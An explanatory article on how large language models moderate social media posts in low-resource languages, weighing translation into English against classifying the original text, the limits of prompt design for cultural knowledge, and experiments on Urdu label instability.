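# Cultural grounding in LLM content moderation across languages: the limits of translation and prompt design

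## How language models moderate posts, and what cultural grounding means

Content moderation means deciding whether a user's post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all the major services, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data. These classifiers are increasingly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast quantities of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. In March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a move towards more advanced AI enforcement (Meta, 2026). The tools run on LLMs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

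LLMs handle languages with plentiful text, such as English, much better than low-resource languages such as Quechua and Swahili, which have little text and few labelled datasets for training. Moderation is also difficult because a post can carry a meaning that only one community would catch, even when every word is translated correctly. Cultural grounding means basing a moderation decision on the knowledge and norms of the community the post comes from.

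### One decision, step by step

When a post in Urdu arrives at a platform whose rules are in English, the system may first translate it, a method researchers call translate-test. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Reddit, compares this with translate-train, in which engineers translate the training data instead and the classifier processes each post in its original language.

The procedure can be very short. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) published the prompts from their experiment on Urdu. They first told the model to act as a professional translator and keep the tone, intensity and meaning, adding "do not soften or sanitise". They then gave the English text back to the same model and asked for one of three labels: HATE if the post "targets a person or group with hatred", OFFENSIVE if it was rude without identity-based hate, and otherwise NORMAL.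 They supplied no labelled examples, which makes this zero-shot prompting; few-shot prompting includes a handful. GPT-4o refused to translate 23 of roughly 4,500 posts, and the researchers dropped them, which a live platform could not do.

A platform's own prompt holds more than this. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as a string of three parts:

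q = instruction + policy + content

The model uses q to produce a probability p that the post violates the policy, and the platform flags the post when p reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, which may be the only hint about who is speaking.

A flag is only a prediction. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. A post that the model scores as harmless stays up.

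Because the model scores posts before people review them, human review protects better against wrongful removal than against missed abuse when a post depends on local knowledge. A reviewer who shares the author's background can approve a harmless post that the model was unsure about. But if a hostile allusion scores 0.02, nobody at the platform looks at it unless a user reports it.

### From word lists to written policies

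The oldest automated moderation tools match text. A keyword filter, for example, blocks any post that contains a listed word, so a user can get past it by changing a letter. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Spotify, describes the shift from these tools to trained classifiers. To build a classifier, human annotators label large numbers of posts according to the platform's guidelines, and engineers adjust a model's internal weights until its predictions match the labels. When the model has already learned general patterns of language, as Google's BERT had, this further training is called fine-tuning. A classifier of this kind weighs each word in context and can pick up some sarcasm and coded language that a filter would miss.

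A prompted LLM needs no training for the task. The platform puts its policy into the prompt and the model applies it, an approach that Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt. Its main attraction is that a platform can change its rules quickly by editing the prompt. A fine-tuned classifier still reflects the labels that annotators gave under the old rules, and relabelling the old data is often impractical. A single general model can also moderate posts in many languages without a labelled dataset for each. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) links the shift to LLMs to the deprecation of Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity. Kara-Isitt and colleagues point out that Perspective API never covered Urdu.

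Prompting loses an advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, which average out individual mistakes. A prompt has to state the whole policy in words, and Palla and colleagues report that just replacing paragraphs with bullet points can change a model's output. Neumann and colleagues explain that instructions from the company that built the model also take priority over the platform's prompt.

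Prompting also loses some cultural knowledge. When an annotator from Chennai marks a Tamil post as abusive, she passes on what she knows about it without having to explain it. A prompted LLM has only what its general training text contained about such posts and what the prompt's author wrote down.

### Guardrail models

Some of the evidence on LLM moderation comes from guardrail models, which screen people's requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers rather than posts that users write for one another. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes a model that relies on role labels to tell a user's prompt from an assistant's response.

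Chance and Chang's audit of how LLMs handle slurs shows that the systems differ a good deal in what they return. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, answers three yes-or-no questions (is the request harmful, is the response harmful, did the chatbot refuse) but names no category. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. To compare these systems on social media posts, Chance and Chang had to treat WildGuard's "harmful request" as a finding that the post used a slur to disparage. The conversion is reasonable, but a guardrail model's poor score on posts may partly reflect the difference between posts and requests.

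### How researchers score a classifier

In a hypothetical example, a system checks 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful. It catches 40 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 others.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not hateful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 95 permitted posts that the system flagged are false positives, and the 10 hateful posts that it passed are false negatives. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really were hateful, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure:

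F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.43

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving each class equal weight however rare it is. Here the harmless class scores about 0.94, so macro-F1 is about 0.69. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a system that flagged nothing would be right on 95% of posts, compared with 89.5% for this system.

F1 also depends on how common hate is in the test set. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) presents a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, 31% of them hateful. If the invented system still caught 80% of hateful posts and flagged 10% of harmless ones, its precision at that proportion would rise to about 78% and its F1 to about 0.79, even though the system itself had not improved. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a system with a respectable F1 on a benchmark with a lot of hate may still wrongly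 remove many posts on a live platform.

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, and people disagree. Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 posts as hateful, and 60 of those are the same posts, they agree on 92% of posts overall. They would agree on 82% if they had each picked their 100 posts at random. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, so it is only about 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement.

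Three native speakers labelled each tweet in ParsHate. Bokaei and colleagues report that the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit, that is, expressed without slurs or open statements. For tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference, it was 0.43, mainly because only some annotators recognised the reference. The team settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. A post is contested when annotators from the same community disagree about it, and if a model is marked wrong on such a post, its answer may only match the minority's view.

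### Knowledge, norms and three kinds of expression

Researchers do not agree on what it means for a model to capture a culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) criticises the field for relying on an assortment of proxies, and argues for treating culture as a process instead of a collection of facts. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) offers a framework that is easier to apply, with four dimensions along which cultures vary: linguistic form and style, common ground (the shared knowledge from which people reason and communicate), aboutness (what people care to convey) and values.

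Moderation depends most heavily on common ground and values, which play different roles. Without common ground, a moderator cannot tell what a post means, and so cannot apply any policy to it, even a single worldwide one. Values determine what should count as a violation. Laws also differ on this. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, cite the contrast between the United States, where free speech law protects hate speech, and the many countries that define it as speech against minorities likely to incite violence or unrest. A platform may choose one set of norms for everybody. One practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies". Under shared norms, a model could understand a post completely and still reach a decision that the post's community rejects,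 and more cultural knowledge would not change that decision.

Three kinds of expression depend most on common ground. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) gives examples of each, collected in interviews with 22 AI specialists, most of whom work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. The interviews establish that such expressions exist, but cannot show how often a particular model gets them wrong.

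**Allusion** conveys meaning by referring to something the audience already knows. A researcher on Tamil reported that in India "shuttlecock" is a derogatory term for Muslim women who wear the burqa. A literal translation is accurate, but it reads as a reference to badminton. Allusions also go out of date. According to a Swahili specialist, people in Kenya used *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred around the 2007–08 election, but by 2022 a phrase from a popular song had replaced it. A model's likely error with an allusion is a false negative, meaning that it fails to flag a hateful post.

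**Sacred vocabulary** is the language of religious life, such as scripture, blessings, and terms for martyrdom or modesty. Here the danger is mostly that a model will flag harmless posts. An industry practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that people say "Allahu Akbar" (God is great) in everyday joy and sorrow, but Western news mentions the phrase mostly in connection with terrorism, and a model trained on that news learns the association.

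**Cultural inversion** occurs when an expression is hostile in one community or use and friendly or neutral in another. One interviewee said that "dawg," a casual word for a friend in the United States, is disrespectful in Kenya, and that "fat" is an insult in America and a compliment in Africa. The second claim generalizes about a whole continent, but it shows how a single scale of offensiveness can be too strict in one place and too lenient in another. Inversion also happens within one language when the targets of an insult adopt it for themselves. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, gives "queer" as a common example. The wording alone may not show whether such a post is hostile, because its meaning depends on who wrote it and for whom. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found no in-group consensus on reclaimed slurs, which means that many of these posts are contested.

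### The two claims in dispute

Critics of LLM moderation argue that translating a post into English strips out cultural knowledge needed to judge it. The specialists whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed raised this objection to machine translation, along with simpler ones, such as Google Translate's tendency to use an outdated form of Sheng, the Kenyan mixture of Swahili and English. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity consider translation into English a potentially good strategy for detection, though it risks losing social and cultural context. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite earlier work on three low-resource South Asian languages in which translating first worked better than prompting in the original language. This is plausible because a model's English may be so much stronger than its Bengali or Urdu that the gain outweighs whatever is lost in translation.

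The same critics consider prompt design inadequate. Prompt design covers the instructions, definitions, personas and examples that a platform fixes before it sees a post, without changing the model. It excludes retrieval, or looking up background for a particular post. Neumann and colleagues argue that prompts alone do not reliably control moderation and cannot replace a community's own deliberation and appeals. Much of their argument concerns accountability and would hold even if models interpreted every allusion correctly. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs is more relevant to cultural knowledge. In their tests of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Chance and Chang also cite earlier work in which adding a policy to the prompt improved hate-speech detection and reduced refusals.

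A platform can write the Indian meaning of "shuttlecock" into its prompt, and that might well work for that word. The dispute is over how much of a community's knowledge anyone could write down in advance, and whether a model would apply it correctly to a post that the prompt's author had not imagined.

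## Why translation and instructions could fail: the theoretical argument

The argument against translation has three premises: members of a community judge a post from its original wording, the translator works only from that wording, and the classifier receives only the translation. If all three hold, even a perfect classifier cannot recover what the translator dropped. The argument against prompt design is less strict because it depends on how people convey things without stating them.

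### What a translation can lose

Let Y be the community's judgement of a post (say, hateful or not), X the original post and T its English translation. Because the translator has only X to work from, the three form a chain:

Y → X → T

For any such chain, information theory gives the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The translation contains at most as much information about the community's judgement as the original does. Accuracy is limited in the same way. Anyone who has the original can translate it and apply any rule that works on translations, so the best rule for originals is at least as accurate as the best rule for translations. The two are equally accurate if the translation keeps every distinction that matters to the judgement.

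The inequality does not apply if the translator knows something about the post that the classifier does not, such as the rest of the thread. A translator's general knowledge of the language makes no difference, since the best possible reader of the original would have it too.

Suppose a language's word for "martyr" has one ending when used in prayers for the dead and another when used in calls for revenge. It occurs in 100 posts, of which 70 are devotional and 30 incite violence. Someone who reads the original can use the ending to classify all 100 correctly. If the translator writes "martyr" every time and nothing else in the English text distinguishes the posts, the classifier's best rule is to pass everything, which is right 70% of the time. The original wording held 0.88 bits of information per post about the correct judgement, and the translation holds none. Changing the threshold does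 not help, because every post gets the same score of 0.3, so the platform either leaves up all 30 inciting posts or removes all 70 prayers.

### Why a model may still do better on the translation

The inequality compares the best possible rules, and real models fall short of them. A model with a weak grasp of the language might judge only 65 of the 100 originals correctly, but could get 70 of the translations right. Translation loses 30 points, but the model's poor reading of the originals loses 35. Translating first improves accuracy whenever it prevents more of the model's own mistakes than it adds by merging posts that differ, so it can help even though the inequality holds. The balance will vary between models and languages, which may be why published comparisons of posts with their translations conflict.

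However, accuracy overstates how well the translation works in this example, because the rule that scores 70% catches no incitement. Suppose the model that reads the originals catches 20 of the 30 inciting posts and wrongly flags 25 of the 70 devotional ones, for an accuracy of 65%. Its F1 on incitement is 0.53, compared with zero for the translation, and its macro-F1 is 0.63, compared with 0.41. A platform that mainly wants to avoid removing prayers might still choose the translation.

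Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They gave roughly 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some of the questions required local cultural knowledge and some did not. For each kind, they calculated the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. The gap on general questions (the global gap) shows how much better the model handles English overall. Subtracting it from the gap on cultural questions (the local gap) gives an estimate of what the local language itself contributes:

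knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The gaps are measured in log-odds. For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average global gap was −1.22. At that gap, a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English has about a 23% chance in the local language. On cultural questions the gap was only −0.27, which corresponds to a 43% chance, so the knowledge gap, the difference between the two, was +0.95. The models still did better in English on cultural questions, but by much less than their general weakness in the two languages would predict. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. On cultural questions, the local language did better than English for Chinese and French, and for most languages in the four proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

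These results fit the invented example well, since translation can perform better even when the original language gives better access to cultural knowledge. But the test used exam questions, and native speakers kept only those that translated well, so it excluded the losses that critics of translation worry about. The general questions also came from an English exam set, while the cultural questions were first written in the local languages. If questions are easier in their original language, part of the knowledge gap comes from the test's design.

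### Reading other languages through English

Giving the model the original post avoids losing meaning in translation, but Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) argue that English may still interfere. Their report *Lost in Translation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, explains that developers train multilingual models on far more English than any other language. Google's mBERT, for example, had 15.5 gigabytes of English text and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba. The model makes up for limited data in other languages by linking words to their English equivalents. In a commentary from the same year, *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, they illustrate this with Turkish. A model that has never seen the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together can still connect them, because it has learned that the English words are used together.

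The same links can carry English associations into languages where they do not apply. English speakers associate doves with peace, but the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an emasculating insult. In Assamese, a language of north-east India, "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a coded attack because it casts local Muslims as foreigners, though the phrase is neutral in many other settings. Nicholas and Bhatia present these as mistakes a model could make, but did not test any model on them. Their report dates from early 2023, and much of it concerns models far smaller than today's.

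Later experiments give the mechanism some support. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studied four open models with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into words. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its inner layers before it produced the French ones. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English in this way ranged from 41% in Aya-23, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2, trained mainly in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists other studies with similar findings. The pattern is not universal, though. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) mentions Japanese-focused models that default to their dominant training language, and evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some concepts that belong to no particular language.

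An English-like state inside a model also does less damage than a separate translation step. A translator removes the original word, and the classifier cannot recover it. Inside a model, information about the original word can survive alongside the English association. Schut and colleagues found that internal representations kept a component specific to each language. A model might represent *uso* as something close to "dove" and still have learned that Basque speakers use it as an insult. The experiments by Schut and colleagues also looked at how models write, which may differ from how they classify. Nicholas and Bhatia's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some errors on original posts, but it does not show that classifying the original is as error-prone as classifying a translation.

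### Implied and coded meaning

Understanding every word perfectly may not be enough, because people often mean more than they say. The philosopher Paul Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that "he hasn't been to prison yet". The remark seems irrelevant, but the listener assumes that the speaker is being cooperative, sees that the remark would make sense if the speaker thought the friend dishonest, and concludes that this is what the speaker means.

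Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, lists what a listener needs to work out what a speaker implies: the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, other background knowledge, and the supposition that both people share all of this. A moderation model receives the words and perhaps a little context. It has to get the background knowledge from its training or its prompt, and it must also judge what the author expected readers to know.

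Grice's theory also gives a reason to expect many implicatures to survive translation. An implicature that depends only on the content of a remark survives rewording, a property Grice called nondetachability, so the remark about prison would carry the same implication in Tamil. The exception is an implicature that depends on the choice of words. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" implies that she sang badly, and a translator who shortens the phrase to "sang" loses that implication.

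An Indian reader would still recognise "shuttlecock" as an insult in an English translation. A model that misses the insult lacks that reader's knowledge, and giving it the original post would help only if the local language made that knowledge easier to retrieve.

Coded speech uses such differences in knowledge deliberately. Grice describes an adult who speaks obscurely in front of a child so that another adult will understand and the child will not. On a platform, the moderator may be in the child's position. Saul's (2018) *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* analyses political messages of this kind, known as dogwhistles. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians use the phrase for the power of Christ.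 A paraphrase such as "miraculous strength" would lose the signal. Bush also made a point of opposing the *Dred Scott* decision, the 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. Abortion opponents often compare that ruling with the one that legalised abortion, so they understood that he was on their side. Even with the case name translated correctly, a foreign reader would need to know the American abortion debate to recognise the signal.

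Some dogwhistles have no hidden statement that a moderator could spell out. Saul describes an experiment in which researchers asked Americans whether to spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes. People's answers depended strongly on their racial attitudes when the question mentioned "violent inner city criminals", but not when it mentioned only "violent criminals". A model could explain correctly what a sentence with "inner city" means and still miss its effect. It is also far from clear that a platform should act on such a common phrase.

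Sometimes the missing information is about the speaker. McCready (2020), in *dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, describes two types of dogwhistle. One signals what sort of person is speaking, and the other has an added meaning that a listener can recover only by recognising that sort of person. Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem. Jusińska (2021) argues that two accounts of them are complementary. In Robin Jeshion's, the word acquires a second, non-derogatory meaning. In Claudia Bianchi's, members of the targeted group echo the insult in a way that shows they reject it, much as a speaker does with irony.

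The difference matters for prompts because a glossary can list a second meaning, but a moderator has to recognise each echo from the speaker and the setting. Even a glossary entry would have to account for who is speaking, since outsiders cannot simply choose to use the friendly sense.

### Four sources of error, and what a prompt can repair

A wrong decision can have at least four causes, and a single post may involve several of them.

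| Source of error | Example | Could a fixed prompt repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning lost in translation | Both forms of a word become "martyr" | Not the classifier's prompt; the translator's might |
| Knowledge the model lacks | The model has never met "shuttlecock" as an insult | Yes, if the prompt's author knew to include it |
| A rule that differs from the community's | The model understands a remark but applies a foreign standard of offence | Often, if the platform accepts the community's rule |
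| Disagreement within the community | Members differ over a reclaimed slur | No, but it can set out whose view to follow |

A fixed prompt is the same for every post, so it contains no information about which of the 100 "martyr" posts incite violence. It can change only the rule that turns text into a decision. Telling the classifier to be careful with religious language might make it pass all the posts instead of flagging them all, but it could not separate the posts that incite violence from the rest. A platform could instead tell the translator to keep the original word in brackets, or show the classifier both the original post and the translation. The best rule that uses both texts is at least as good as the best rule that uses only one, although a text that a real model reads badly might distract it.

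The data-processing inequality does not, however, limit how far a prompt can make up for missing knowledge. A prompt can supply general facts about a language and bring out knowledge that a model has but does not use. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but "green", the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

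They then tested seven models on two-option questions about names, cities and customs, in languages including Turkish and Bengali. Asking in English and adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" usually worked better than asking in the local language without naming the country, often by more than 10 percentage points. This favours translation combined with a simple prompt. But naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, and a moderator that relies on stereotypes could misjudge people who do not fit them. Choosing a likely Turkish name is also much easier than recognising a hostile allusion, and other researchers have found models that know a community's taboos but do not apply them.

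Prompts look most promising where the model understands the post but applies the wrong rule. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) notes that developers train models for safety mostly on English data, and that Western regulation and policy shaped the categories of harm in most benchmarks. If a model has learned a standard of offence that a community does not share, the platform can write the community's standard into the prompt. The model then has the information it needs, though it may not follow the standard reliably.

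Disagreement within a community limits how well any method can match its members' judgments. If 60% of them consider a post hateful and 40% do not, any label will contradict at least 40% of them. When Saul presented her reading of "wonder-working power" in the United States, some Christians thought it exactly right, while others thought it would make Bush's sentence heretical. Some apparent disagreement comes from missing knowledge, as with the Persian tweets in ParsHate whose references only some annotators recognised. Explaining the references might lead those annotators to agree, but it would not resolve disagreement between people who understand a post equally well and differ about what is acceptable.

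### Larger models and longer prompts

One reply to the critics is that larger models will simply learn the culture, and there is good evidence that they learn more of it. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country helped the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 by 35 points and the 27-billion version by 22, because the larger model needed less prompting. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in most of the families they compared by size also did better on cultural questions in the local language relative to English, though the knowledge gap itself tended to level off.

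Translation becomes less attractive as models gain cultural knowledge. In the "martyr" example, a better model could rise from 65% towards 100% on the originals, but it would stay at 70% on the translations however much it knew. So although larger models weaken the claim that models lack cultural knowledge, they give platforms more reason to let models read the original.

Size helps less with codes that are new or that few people use. In Kenya, *madoadoa* gave way to a phrase from a popular song, and if a model's training ended before such a change, its training data would include the song but not its hateful use. The model might still infer the meaning, since an implicature in Grice's sense must be something a listener can work out. But it would need enough context to detect that something was odd, and people who write coded posts try not to give outsiders that context.

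The other reply is that a long enough prompt could contain the relevant cultural knowledge, and nothing in information theory rules this out. A platform could ask Tamil speakers to write several hundred pages on insults, religious formulas and local history, and include them in the prompt for every post. This could work well for expressions the writers knew about, but the practical difficulties are serious. The platform would have to find suitable writers, and Nicholas and Bhatia point out that a company moderating inflammatory posts in Bosnia and Herzegovina would need people who know several languages and ethnic conflicts and are unbiased about all of them. The writers would also have to keep up with changes in usage.

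Coded words are often also ordinary words. Suppose 1,000 posts mention shuttlecocks and 20 of them use the word as an insult. A model that flags every post matching the glossary entry would have a precision of 2%. To do better, it has to judge how the author is using the word, and the entry can only partly explain how to do that. Grice adds that the list of things a speaker could be implying may be open-ended, in which case no glossary could be complete. A platform could have staff add notes on new expressions every day and let software pick the relevant note for each post, but that is retrieval, which goes beyond prompt design.

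### What experiments should find

The argument leads to several predictions that researchers can check:

- Translation should help most where a model reads the original language badly. As models improve in that language, the benefit should shrink and eventually reverse.
- The harm from translation should be concentrated in posts whose exact wording matters, such as religious formulas and puns. Bilingual members of the community can test this by judging the translation alone. If they can still recognise the hostility and the model cannot, the translation is not to blame.
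- A definition or a persona in the prompt should mostly make a model stricter or more lenient, trading false positives against false negatives. It should improve both only where the model already has the relevant knowledge or the prompt supplies it.
- A glossary should help with the expressions that it lists and do little for new ones. A note explaining the reference in a particular post should help with both.
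- On contested posts, no method should agree with individual members of the community more often than the majority view does.

The critics' claim would be hard to defend if a model given only a translation and a fixed prompt matched native speakers on recent allusions that the prompt did not mention.

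## Experiments that compare a post with its translation

The most direct way to test translation is to compare the labels a model gives a post in its original language and in English. In August 2026, Kara-Isitt and colleagues published such an experiment on Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers. They gave five models about 4,500 posts each from five existing datasets, and each model labelled both the original post and its own English translation.

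The researchers report two rates. Label instability is the share of posts whose label changed between the two versions. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share that a model labeled hateful or offensive in English but normal in the original. The last column below is label instability minus the missed-in-Urdu rate.

| Model | Label changed | Flagged in English, passed in Urdu | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
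| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

Translation changed about one label in six for the three large commercial models and more than one in four for the two small open models. Newer models have since replaced all five. The gap between the large and small models is far too big to be chance, but the team's significance tests for the missed-in-Urdu rate look unreliable. They give p = 1.00 for the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.6%) and Llama-3.1 (6.5%), which cannot be right for rates measured on more than 4,300 shared posts.

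### What the changed labels consist of

For every model, only a minority of the changes are cases where the model missed harm in Urdu. For GPT-4o, these cases account for 2.4 of the 18.0 points. In the other cases, the model flagged the post only in Urdu or changed its label between "hate" and "offensive".

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the posts that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled differently in Urdu and English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested whether each model's totals for the three labels (hate, offensive and normal) differed between the two languages, and for Gemini the difference was small (a Stuart–Maxwell statistic of 9.63). The posts it flagged only in Urdu must therefore have been about as common as those it flagged only in English, and together they made up between 3% and 6% of all posts. The remaining 6% to 9% moved between hate and offensive, which matters only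 if a platform treats the two differently. For the two small models, the researchers' diagram of label changes shows many posts going from hate or offensive in Urdu to normal in English, so translating those posts first would have made the models more lenient.

The study does not show whether that leniency would be a mistake, because the researchers did not check the labels for the two versions against the human labels that came with the datasets. Calling a post "missed in Urdu" assumes that the English label is correct, but a translation can make a harmless post look hostile. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel whose caption Google Translate renders as "You made me hate girls". In Arabic it is an exaggerated complaint, roughly "you've put me off dating", but a model reading the English took it for hatred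 of women. The Urdu study's measure would count this false positive as harm that the model missed in the original.

The measure can also understate the problem. If a model misses an allusion in both languages, its label stays the same and the post counts as stable. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found 1,216 posts, more than a fifth of the collection, that the original annotators had marked as hate but all five models called normal in the original wording. That share is far higher than any model's missed-in-Urdu rate. Some of the human labels may be wrong. The team mentions that annotators had marked a post defending a religious minority as hate. Nobody has reviewed the other posts, so the number of real misses is unknown.

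### The check with other translation systems

A model that translates its own input might carry its misunderstandings into the English, or soften the post. To check for this, the researchers translated 125 posts with Google Translate and with a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. They could repeat the test only on the three large models because the services that had supplied the two small ones no longer offered them. The table gives the share of translated posts whose label differed from the original's.

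| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

Google's translations changed about as many labels as the models' own translations, so self-translation probably did not inflate the main result much. NLLB-200's translations changed up to twice as many, most likely because it translates Urdu less well. The missed-in-Urdu rates in this sample are too small to compare. They ranged from 2.4% to 5.6% for GPT-4o and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Claude, so each rate represents only two to seven posts.

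The models gave Google's and NLLB-200's English translations of a post the same label only 76.8% to 86.4% of the time. That is no more often than they gave the Urdu original and Google's translation the same label. Both translations were in the same language and script, so a change of wording alone can produce this much instability.

The study's English control does not help separate these effects. The researchers ran 1,000 English posts through the same procedure and found no changed labels, but English posts need no translation, so the two versions were identical and the result had to be zero. A more useful control would have paraphrased the English posts, or translated them into another language and back, to measure how many labels change when only the wording changes.

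### Script or comprehension

Kara-Isitt and colleagues conclude that the missed posts reflect "not a failure of comprehension but of script-conditioned safety behaviour". This is plausible, because a model that can translate a hostile post and then recognise the hostility in its own translation must have understood much of the original.

However, for most posts the experiment changed script and language together. Separating their effects would require the same Urdu posts in both Nastaliq, the form of Perso-Arabic script in which Urdu is usually printed, and Latin letters, which many Urdu speakers use online. About two-fifths of the posts were in Latin letters, and every model's labels were most stable on these. This fits the idea that script matters, but the Latin-script posts came from different datasets than the Nastaliq posts. One of the two Latin-script datasets also mixed Urdu with English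 and came from a study of emotion, so there was less to translate and perhaps less hate speech on which labels could differ.

A model can also understand a post only in part. The prompt required a one-word label, so the model could not work through an Urdu sentence before answering. Translating the post first lets it do that, so it may understand the post better the second time. The two small models, which probably have the weakest Urdu, changed the most labels, as one would expect if comprehension were the problem. The experiment shows that these models moderated Urdu posts inconsistently, but it does not identify the cause.

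*Unseen Harm* did not include human readers, who would have been a useful comparison because some posts may really read differently in English. Two related studies did include them. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), people largely agreed on how urgent an emergency was, whatever language they read about it in, while Llama 3.2 rated the same gas leak differently in different languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (Usman, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) is closer to moderation. Bilingual experts prepared English versions of 510 tweets from an English, Urdu and Spanish collection, and annotators from all three language groups then labelled the English text. Their agreement across groups (kappa) was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 among Urdu speakers labelling Urdu tweets.

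Outsiders can therefore judge some posts from a translation nearly as consistently as insiders judge the originals. Usman and colleagues made this easier by training the annotators together and discussing culture-specific insults with them. They also found the tweets by searching for keywords, many of them swear words, so much of the hostility was explicit. The result provides little evidence about allusion, but it makes it less likely that instability on plain abuse comes from meaning that cannot be expressed in English.

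### Evidence for English

In favour of translating first, Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and on identifying a text's topic, using English texts and their Bangla, Hindi and Urdu versions. The texts were originally in English, however, and included no hate speech. GPT-4's macro-F1 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another was 0.87 in English and 0.65 in Urdu. On identifying topics, it was 0.84 in both languages.

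The same group did test hate speech in a companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Speak All Languages Equally?* (2024). Hasan, Tarannum and colleagues used Google Translate to translate English tweets into Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. GPT-4's macro-F1 was 0.63 in English, 0.45 in Hindi and 0.39 in Bangla and Urdu. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because GPT-4 failed to give a usable label for many Bangla and Urdu posts and the researchers counted these as errors.

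English was also the original language here, so the design cannot show whether GPT-4 handled English better or handled originals better than machine translations. Benchmarks that translate English posts into other languages have the same weakness. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. Neither tested the case where a platform translates an Urdu post into English.

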